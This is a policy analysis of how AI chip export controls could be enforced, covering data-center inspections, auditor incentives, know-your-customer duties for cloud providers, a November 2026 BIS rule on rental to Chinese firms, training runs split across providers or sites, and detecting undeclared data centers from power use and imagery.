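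Rehman, who objects to the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits, notes that nuclear inspectors use surprise visits alongside scheduled ones. A mixture also makes sense for data centers, since a full inventory takes preparation and an honest operator may need to clear the visit with its customers. Surprise visits abroad work only if the host state lets inspectors in without a long negotiation.

What an inspection can establish also depends on its purpose. Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. That kind of check doesn't show where the chips will be six months later.

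### What BIS can afford

IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, with more visits to larger sites, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months.

A simple case gives the same number. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 140 sites, and inspectors make 420 visits in six months, an average of three per site. If they choose sites at random, the chance that they never visit a particular site is (139/140)⁴²⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that a visit always exposes the diversion. If inspectors miss it half the time, they need twice as many visits.

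If each visit cost $20,000, 840 visits a year per million chips would cost about $17 million. That is only $17 a year for a chip priced at around $30,000, but the total would take almost 9% of BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million, which also has to cover processing licenses and policing exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts.

The administration asked to increase the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by more than 50% for fiscal 2026, according to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), and asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* predicts that even the full $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, and recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

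Staff may be harder to find than money. According to press reports in 2024, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If a two-person team can do four proper inspections a month, 70 inspections a month would require about 35 people who know both servers and export law.

### Auditors who work for the company they audit

IAPS proposes that importers of AI chips hire for-profit auditors accredited by BIS. The auditors would visit data centers at random, count the servers and inspect a few more closely. The importers would pay for this instead of the US government, and the auditors could develop cheaper methods. The number of auditors could also grow with the number of chips, whereas a government agency's staff usually doesn't.

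An auditor who finds a violation may lose a client. Megaspeed, for example, has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm may do careful work, and a full list of serial numbers would be valuable, but a law firm has a duty to its client, and the client can often decide which findings to disclose.

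Accreditation would help if BIS rechecked some of the audits. Suppose it repeats 5% of them, and an auditor caught in a false report loses a business worth $10 million. The expected loss from a false report is then $500,000. That would strongly deter ordinary carelessness, but a smuggler with $510 million worth of servers to move could easily pay the auditor more than that.

A better remedy is to stop importers from choosing their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this approach in a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just under the legal limit, even where the true level was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories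 reduced their pollution. BIS could do the same and fund the audits with a fee on chip exports, so importers would still bear the cost.

### Which IAEA tools carry over to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs. Many rely on measuring nuclear material and have no direct equivalent for chips. The paper discusses three in detail and rates how feasible an AI version would be.

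A database of public information gets the highest rating. The IAEA's system collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. A similar database for AI could include shipping information on chips, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because AI developers already publish some information about their models but can choose what to leave out.

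The inventory list, the tool closest to a data-center inspection, gets the lowest rating. A nuclear facility must itemize all its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares this list with what its inspectors find. For AI, operators would confidentially submit a list of their chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

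That seems right for a treaty, but too pessimistic for export controls. BIS already requires regular reports from the data-center operators it has approved in advance, and it could make an inventory a condition of other licenses. According to Rehman, the Chip Security Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

The IAEA's method of combining evidence may be the most useful thing to borrow. About once a year, it compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and reports from outside sources. Journalists found the Megaspeed gap in much the same way, by comparing customs data with a seller's count.

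### Keys between visits, people at the rack

With device keys, an inspector could query every running chip overnight instead of opening 59 servers, and would leave with a list of individual chips to compare with export records and other sites. Companies already use this kind of check at scale. Google, for example, remotely verifies that the chips in its data centers are uncompromised, according to CNAS.

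Keys also help between visits. Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras behind so they don't have to measure everything again when they return. Regular pings could do a similar job for chips that inspectors have found present and intact.

Inspectors can look for tampering that a chip's signed reply doesn't reveal, such as an opened package, a broken seal or an unexplained device on the network cable.

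Inspectors can also find machines that no registry lists, such as old servers or Huawei's chips, because these still take up space and need cables. An inspector who follows every cable from a declared cluster may find a room that isn't on the floor plan.

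## What a cloud provider can know about its customers

An inspector can count every chip in a data center without learning who uses them. The cloud provider is better placed to find out because it contracts with and bills each customer. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require the provider to check its customers, keep records, and report warning signs to the government.

A cloud provider's payment records show who pays for an account, and company registers may show who controls the paying company. The provider's own meters record how much compute the customer uses. Finding out what the customer computes is much harder, partly because providers sell privacy as a feature.

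### What the provider sees without opening the customer's work

Providers usually bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate the most computation a customer could have run. Customers rarely share an AI chip, so all of a chip's computation can usually be attributed to one account.

Providers learn more about customers who place large orders. Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS that December, that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. A big training run also needs thousands of chips on one fast network. The provider often designs the cluster for that customer, so it knows how many chips there are and how they are connected before the job starts.

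Once the job is running, network traffic helps distinguish training from serving users. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange results in a regular rhythm, while fairly little data enters or leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and traffic dips when its users are asleep. Power draw tends to follow the same patterns. The provider can learn little about the purpose of the work from these patterns, because a model for forecasting storms and one for designing weapons could produce very similar traffic.

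To learn the purpose of a customer's computation, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which its contracts generally forbid. Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, can also make this technically impossible. The provider can ask the customer, but Egan and Heim (2023) acknowledge in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the provider would struggle to verify the answer.

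### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would check any customer whose total use approached a threshold, initially set at about the compute used to train the largest models of the day. The customer would supply incorporation papers, a list of directors, and identity details for each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would compare these with government lists and report high-risk cases, such as a customer with unclear funding or one that wanted far more compute than leading models need.

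A customer's total grows as it rents, so the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access.

Heim and Egan then applied the scheme to export controls. A provider can close an account at any time, whereas a seller can't recall an exported chip. They therefore advised against barring all Chinese customers from large amounts of compute, and recommended refusing only companies on lists such as the Entity List and monitoring the rest. They argued that a wider ban would take business from US providers and push Chinese developers toward domestic chips or less regulated countries, and that the US government would then see less of what those developers did.

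However, closing an account doesn't take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, so the provider has to notice the problem during the training run. A company that isn't on any list today could also hand its model to a military later.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and others, proposed a larger role for providers. They would protect customers' models from theft, keep records for regulators, verify some of what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. This would make them intermediaries for domestic AI regulation as well as export controls.

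Experience in banking suggests that such a duty needs credible penalties. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A cloud scheme with a high threshold would cost much less, since Egan and Heim counted fewer than a dozen developers capable of a run of 10²⁶ operations, though that number has surely grown since 2023.

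### What US law requires

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that was the closest the United States came to a general know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud companies. It would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and required providers to report foreigners who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order from the end of President Trump's first term, and the reports on training were based on one from President Biden. The rule was still not final in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the older order remained in force.

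Congress has been considering narrower measures, including the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the IANS news report *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This permission would add little if providers already had a general duty to report.

The more important bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the authority to require licenses for remote access to advanced chips. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, a sponsor quoted by Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such access. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The Senate had not voted by late July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote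 Possibility* (2026) named the annual defense bill as one possible route into law. The final text of that bill is still pending.

The Senate and House versions differ in which services they cover. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the Senate text covers only customers who rent the machines directly. It would not cover a customer who uploads data to a managed platform that runs the training on the same chips. The House text seems broad enough to include finished software, so it could let BIS control foreign access to American AI models. IAPS recommends covering managed platforms, and setting clear limits if Congress includes software too.

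Without waiting for Congress, BIS used a November 2026 rule to regulate the chips that make the rental possible. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

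A provider can't stay under the limit by spreading chips over several buildings that operate as one system, because the rule counts these "linked data centers" together. The rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

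The rule creates a KYC duty in practice, since a data center can't tell whether it needs a license without finding out where its customers' ultimate parents are. It is also much stricter than Heim and Egan recommended, because it covers every large Chinese customer whether or not the company is on a list. The courts may have to decide whether BIS can regulate rental this way without the Remote Access Security Act, but BIS's powers over the chips themselves are much better established.

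Export licenses can impose more explicit duties. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China, the exporter must list any remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The application must also describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and commit the receiving facility to limiting its cloud services, including training, to prevent unauthorized use. BIS says it will routinely check parts of these certifications. Checking will be harder in China than in most countries, but BIS can at least compare the list of users with later evidence.

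### Chinese companies using chips abroad

Before November, a Chinese company could often rent a chip that it couldn't lawfully buy. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that this requirement was still in force. But a Malaysian company that bought the same chips could generally rent them to a Chinese customer without a license.

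The Wall Street Journal reported one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, and the customer for them was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. This apparently broke no US rule at the time. Today the same arrangement would exceed the November threshold about six or seven times over.

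In another case the Journal reported that year, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train models on servers with Nvidia chips. The company had rented the servers through a Malaysian entity with local directors and an offshore parent.

IAPS cites an estimate that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's compute by about 60%, which implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a base of about 2 million, which would make the increase about a third. Rental seems to be on the same scale as smuggling, and much of the rental was legal until recently.

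The table shows how the November rule changed the position of some typical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A company with headquarters in China buys H100s for its own data center in Malaysia | License needed since November 2023 | License needed |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s to rent to a company in China | Generally lawful without a license | License needed |
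| A Malaysian company rents out 500 H100s it already owns to a company in China, and has no other such customers | Generally lawful without a license | Still below the threshold |
| Someone ships H100s from Malaysia to China without a license | Breach | Breach |

Although such rentals are generally lawful, some may still break separate rules, such as those restricting support for military users. The November rule also includes claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

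A location check would have found nothing wrong in Jakarta, because it times a message from a landmark server to the chip and back. The result is the same whether the person using the chip is in Jakarta or Shanghai.

### A large training run split over five providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the number of chips is

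10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

A single provider would notice an order that size. If the customer splits the job evenly over five providers, it needs about 5,800 chips at each, and each provider sees 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 20% of the threshold, too little to trigger the 50% warning in the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. Banks use the term "structuring" for a similar tactic, in which customers divide large cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

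If all five reported their large customers to one regulator, the regulator could add the shares and find the full 10²⁶ operations. But the total wouldn't prove that the customer had done a single training run of that size. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer can use two to four times as much compute on a whole project as on the final training run, because of experiments and failed attempts. If a customer used 10²⁶ operations in total, its final training run might have used only 2.5 × 10²⁵.

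Network traffic could help to show whether clusters at five different providers are training one model together, because they would have to exchange updates, unlike clusters doing unrelated work. A full copy of a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each would be 810 gigabytes. Sending one every hour takes about 1.8 gigabits per second, which a provider could measure but might mistake for routine backups. Regular transfers of the same size among all five providers would be much more suspicious, but only someone with records from several of them would see the pattern.

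Heim and Egan suggested that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much compute US providers supply to each region. A 100-day run could finish before the next report arrived. To stop the run, the regulator would need reports every few weeks, or an immediate alert when a customer's combined use crossed a warning level.

Pooling can expose confidential information, because a developer's compute use reveals how much it is spending and perhaps when its next model is due. The providers are also competitors, and some train models of their own, so US antitrust law may restrict what they can tell each other. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. It works only if a customer uses the same identifier with every provider, so it would not match a customer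 that used a different front company, with its own tax number, at each one.

If cloud providers reported only to the government, they would not have to share information with competitors, and investigators could look for common owners. But the reports would form a database of nearly every large AI project, which would be an attractive target for spies and hackers. Foreign customers might also move to providers outside the scheme to avoid being reported.

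The November rule is much harder to avoid by splitting. A Chinese developer with 5,800 H100s at each of the five providers would be far above the 760-chip limit at every one. It would need at least 39 unconnected data centers to stay below the limit, and training a model across that many sites would be slow and awkward. A low threshold therefore reduces the need for pooling but leaves many more customers to check.

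### Front companies, resellers and dishonest providers

A front company can have genuine incorporation papers and a working bank account, so the provider has to find out who really owns it. Owners can hide by keeping their stakes below 25% or putting shares in other people's names. Egan and Heim expected a US rule to help by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners from January 2024. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

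The provider can also look for other signs, such as logins from a restricted country or large data transfers to one. It would not see a transfer like the one made by the engineers who flew to Malaysia, because data carried in a suitcase never crosses its network.

Front companies are easier to spot when their orders are very large. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, each fifth of the split run would cost about $70 million. A new company with no products and $70 million to spend on compute should attract attention, and a government team could investigate every customer of that size. But renting 760 chips for 100 days would cost about $9 million, which many ordinary start-ups could plausibly spend. Checks under the November rule will therefore have to pick out front companies from a much larger group of honest customers.

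When a provider sells through a reseller, it may see one account using 5,000 chips without seeing the fifty customers who share them. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate sublessors where relevant. The November rule counts compute supplied "to or for" the companies it covers, so using a reseller shouldn't remove the need for a license if the parties know who the real user is. But a provider usually knows only what its reseller tells it. The provider could require resellers by contract to disclose customers above a certain size and allow audits, and could refuse to renew the contracts of those that don't comply.

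A KYC duty is weakest when the provider is dishonest. The provider can leave a customer out of its reports or record the customer under another name, and the regulator may have no other source. Rewards for whistleblowers, penalties and the threat of losing future chip supplies would help, but they are more likely to deter a large US cloud company than a small specialist that earns most of its income from one forbidden customer. A company that uses its own chips has no outside provider to report on it.

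Signed usage reports from the chips could make the regulator less dependent on the provider's honesty. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips and reports that 4,000 stood idle for three months. If the chips' records showed that all 10,000 had been busy, the regulator would know that the provider's report was false.

However, the provider could report the correct total and lie about who used the chips. It might report that 700 chips served Chinese companies and 9,300 served everyone else, when the real split was 5,000 and 5,000. The chips' records would still match the reported total, because they show how much work the chips did, not who paid for it. A chip could require a digital credential from the customer before each job, but someone would still have to check who was behind the credential.

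## Compute owned outside the major cloud providers

A KYC duty works only where one company supplies compute to another and the supplier answers to the regulator. A developer that trains on chips in its own data center has no provider to check it, and a small provider in a country without such a duty doesn't have to check its customers. Egan and Heim noticed this problem in 2023 and suggested that the US government could treat large in-house clusters as "compute providers", so that technology companies would keep records of their own use, but they left the details to later research.

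Several kinds of owner fall into this gap. Google and Meta train models in data centers they own. Specialist rental companies, or neoclouds, range from CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity, to firms with a few racks. Governments own supercomputers, some for military work. Universities and ordinary companies buy clusters for research or to keep their data private. Some projects pool the chips of many small owners over the internet.

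### How much compute is outside

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Others owned the remaining 29%, but these five companies also keep many of their chips for their own use. Meta had no cloud business in 2025. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to Google Cloud, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table counts the rest of Google's compute and all of Meta's as self-supply. Its shares are approximate and based on Epoch AI's estimates, which put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

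| Owner | Share of world compute, end of 2025 | Who could check the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 35% | The provider, except when it uses its own chips |
| Google, for Google Cloud | 12.5% | Google, except when it runs its own models |
| Google, for everything else | 12.5% | Nobody outside Google |
| Meta | 11.5% | Nobody outside Meta |
| xAI | 3% | Nobody outside xAI, until it began renting out chips in 2026 |
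| Chinese companies | 5% | Chinese providers, where there is one |
| All others | 20% | Neoclouds can check their customers; other owners have none |

A duty limited to the largest cloud companies would therefore reach at most 47.5% of the world's compute. The true figure is lower, because Google Cloud's share includes the compute that runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates this at about a third of Google Cloud's compute, or 4% of the world's, though the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Amazon and Microsoft also use an unknown amount of their cloud compute themselves.

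About half of the compute used by the leading AI developers comes from chips that they or their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI together used 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost all of them self-supplied in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, together used 2.9 million. These estimates put the self-supplied share at 52%, though uncertainty about DeepMind's figure means it could be anywhere between 47% and 59%.

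### What the ownership data miss

The figure for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and chips that the companies rent abroad, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes. Smuggled chips would add about 3% of the world total by Epoch AI's median estimate. The data also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which are few. The data don't show which country a chip is in, and they include many chips that haven't been installed yet.

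The biggest weakness for an enforcer is the 20% in the last row, which Epoch AI can't break down. Epoch thinks neoclouds are probably the most important group in it. Nvidia made about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to government-supported "sovereign AI" projects, but companies seem to own most of those too.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They found that companies owned about 80% of the combined performance of these systems in early 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. Governments and universities owned about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership.

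The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's compute but none of Apple's. Governments tend to publish more about their systems than companies do, so the true public share may be below 15%, unless secret military clusters offset this. The dataset also includes only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. By March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s, so it contains almost no information about small clusters.

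### A developer with its own cluster

In March 2025, the leading AI supercomputer was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion worth of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. At 40% of peak speed, it could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks without any cloud provider knowing.

The best substitute here is to make owners register large clusters. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, similarly required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 50,000 to 100,000 H100s depending on the number format.

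Registration needs no new chip features, and a company would find it hard to leave a 300-megawatt site off the list. However, the regulator learns only what the owner could train, not what it actually trained.

Register entries also go out of date. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. A KYC duty could apply to xAI from then on, although it couldn't have a year earlier. Owners should have to update the register when they start renting out a large part of a cluster, instead of waiting for an annual report.

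### A rental company in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the disputed chip count, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Whether or not Megaspeed diverted any chips, its case shows that a company almost unknown outside the industry can own around 1% of the world's AI compute.

Such a company has customers, so the natural substitute is to extend know-your-customer duties to it. Singapore and Malaysia could do this by law. The United States has to do so through the supply of chips, as the November rule does.

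The cost of compliance should be manageable for all but the smallest providers. A company that rents out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour, 70% of the time, earns about $12 million a year, and a compliance officer's $150,000 salary would be just over 1% of that. For a company with 50 chips, the same salary would be about a quarter of revenue, so it makes sense to exempt providers with fewer than a few hundred chips.

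But the regulator first has to know that the provider exists, and Malaysia's request to Washington suggests that the regulator may not know. Reports of sales and transfers would supply the providers' names, and the regulator could then tell those companies to check their customers. Location reports from the chips would help only if the chips went missing.

### A state laboratory

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in the 2025 dataset. Its performance was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 22% of Colossus's, and it cost around $600 million. The US government uses it mainly for nuclear weapons research.

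Know-your-customer rules don't fit government-owned clusters, because the government is both the owner and the main user. This hardly matters for a domestic rule, since the president or Congress can order a government laboratory to report to someone with the right security clearance. Foreign governments' compute is harder to track. If a foreign government buys chips from Nvidia or AMD, sales reports show roughly how much compute it has. But if a Chinese military laboratory buys from Huawei, no American company has a record of the sale, and registration depends on China's willingness to declare the cluster. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. Pilz and colleagues presume that they wanted to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions, and suggest that governments collect intelligence on each other's compute.

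Hardware reports are the least promising substitute in this case, because a weapons laboratory would probably keep its machines off outside networks, and no government would let a rival's chip designer monitor those machines except perhaps under a treaty.

### The argument that hardware follows the chip

The case for on-chip mechanisms in this gap is that a device key stays in the chip whoever owns it, while a know-your-customer (KYC) duty binds a company. If owners without a KYC duty hold a large share of the world's chips, a feature in the chip could be the only way to reach them all.

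The ownership figures support the claim that large shares of compute are outside the reach of the large clouds' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The claim that no other form of enforcement reaches the owners is much weaker. Google, Meta and xAI own more than half of this compute, and all three are American companies that Congress could regulate directly. Sales reports could identify most of the other owners.

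A single feature also wouldn't reach every owner. About three-quarters of Google's compute is in TPUs, AI chips that Google designs for itself. A mechanism in Nvidia's chips wouldn't cover TPUs, and if the law required one in TPUs, Google would build the mechanism used to monitor it. Huawei's chips pose the same problem for anyone outside China. The argument therefore works best for Nvidia and AMD chips held by small owners, especially after an unreported resale.

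Chips already in use lack new governance features, which is a common objection to on-chip governance, but their share of the world's AI compute could shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling and every new chip had the features, chips without them would fall to a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. The old chips would still work, though, and 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Colossus had. A treaty that capped training runs would therefore have to account for old chips until they wore out.

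Another objection is that small clusters don't matter. A university that spent a whole year training one model on 500 H100s, at 40% of peak, would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A regulator enforcing rules about large training runs could reasonably ignore a cluster of that size, unless hundreds of such owners could train a model together.

### Training across many sites

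Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one developer splits a run over several of its clusters, from decentralized training, in which many independent owners contribute chips. People often confuse the two in policy debates.

Both rely on methods that reduce communication between sites. Normally, the parts of a training run exchange results after every step. With a method called DiLoCo, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for perhaps 100 steps before it shares anything. If θ_old is the set of parameters after the last exchange and θ_m is what site *m* has now, the average change over *M* sites is

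Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

The sites use Δ to calculate a new shared set of parameters and continue from there. If they exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they send about a hundredth as much.

Large developers have good reasons to split training across sites. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets sites train without waiting for each other. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, a conventional run did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a run split into 16 independent parts. In real experiments on thousands of chips, the method produced models of similar quality to those from conventional training. Developers also want to get around limits on how much power one place can supply, although Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*,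 expects them to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

This kind of splitting is a problem for a register that counts compute one building at a time, as Biden's order did. The solution is to add up all the compute a company owns, which works because the sites are still large and have one owner.

Decentralized training is harder to oversee but much smaller in scale. The best example so far is the 72-billion-parameter model described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Participants trained it over ordinary internet connections and could join and leave freely. About 20 took part at a time, each with eight B200s, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). They exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed by a factor of more than 146. The model scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly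 twice as much text. It did somewhat worse than Llama on several tests of common sense.

The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). That is a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. In other projects, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes training a model with 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos also notes that joining the Covenant run cost about $50 an hour, which kept most people out.

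In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five years or a little more if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue, because it thinks the technical problems are probably solvable but volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

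Splitting a training run across sites also wastes compute. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and extrapolates that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one. The table applies this extrapolation to the earlier example of a 100-day run that needs about 29,000 H100s at a single site.

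| H100s per site | Sites needed if splitting cost nothing | Sites needed with the loss | Total H100s with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 | 5 | 7 or 8 | 43,000 |
| 760 | 39 | about 90 | 70,000 |
| 64 | about 450 | about 2,000 | 127,000 |

These figures are rough, and better methods could reduce the loss. Still, a developer hiding such a run in clusters of 64 chips would need more than four times as many chips, and someone would have to buy or rent them all. This supports the view of Kryś and colleagues that export controls remain relevant.

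The table may understate how easily newer kinds of training can be spread over small sites. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. Separate machines can generate the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need little contact with each other. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and about four-fifths of the compute went into generating attempts. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, they may be able to spread a larger share of their training over small sites with little loss of efficiency.

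*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls distributed training the strongest skeptical argument in the literature and warns that, within a decade, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. This warning is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast, which covers only the next few years.

For now, even a training run open to anyone has parts a regulator could find. Participants in the Covenant run uploaded their updates to storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a validator chose which ones to use. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with a court order to Cloudflare, although a group that expected this could have arranged its storage differently.

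## Finding undeclared data centers from power use and imagery

An undeclared site is a data center, or a hidden part of one, that its operator hasn't reported to enforcers. A court order to an internet company helps only if someone already knows that a training run exists, and registers, customer checks and pings all start from a known owner, customer or chip. To find an undeclared site, enforcers have to look for the physical traces of a large number of chips.

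Detection from power use and imagery is the only one of these mechanisms that needs neither consent nor governed chips. A satellite can photograph a building without anyone's permission, even if the chips inside have no device keys or came from Huawei. The photograph shows that a site exists, but not who owns the chips or what they compute.

Finding a data center can be enough to enforce a treaty that bans undeclared clusters, but it is much less useful for export controls. Smuggled chips can sit in an ordinary Chinese data center that nobody is trying to hide, and a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside were smuggled or bought legally.

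### How much power a cluster needs

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling brings the total to roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 130 megawatts for a cluster of this size, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150. A cluster of 1,000 needs only about 1.4 megawatts, similar to what a hospital or a large hotel uses.

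Newer chips do more computing per watt. The two largest sites in data that Epoch AI published in April 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, each have about a million H100-equivalents. Their computing equipment needs a little over 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole facility needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, which brings the total to roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

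Computing power per watt should keep improving. At another site, Epoch AI projects that a building due in July 2028 will add about 400,000 H100-equivalents with only 79 megawatts of computing equipment. Including cooling, that is about 0.26 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, less than a fifth of the figure for an actual H100.

### Signs visible from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so cooling equipment is usually the most revealing part of a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for rectangular units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Factories and warehouses may have one or two of these, but the combination is distinctive.

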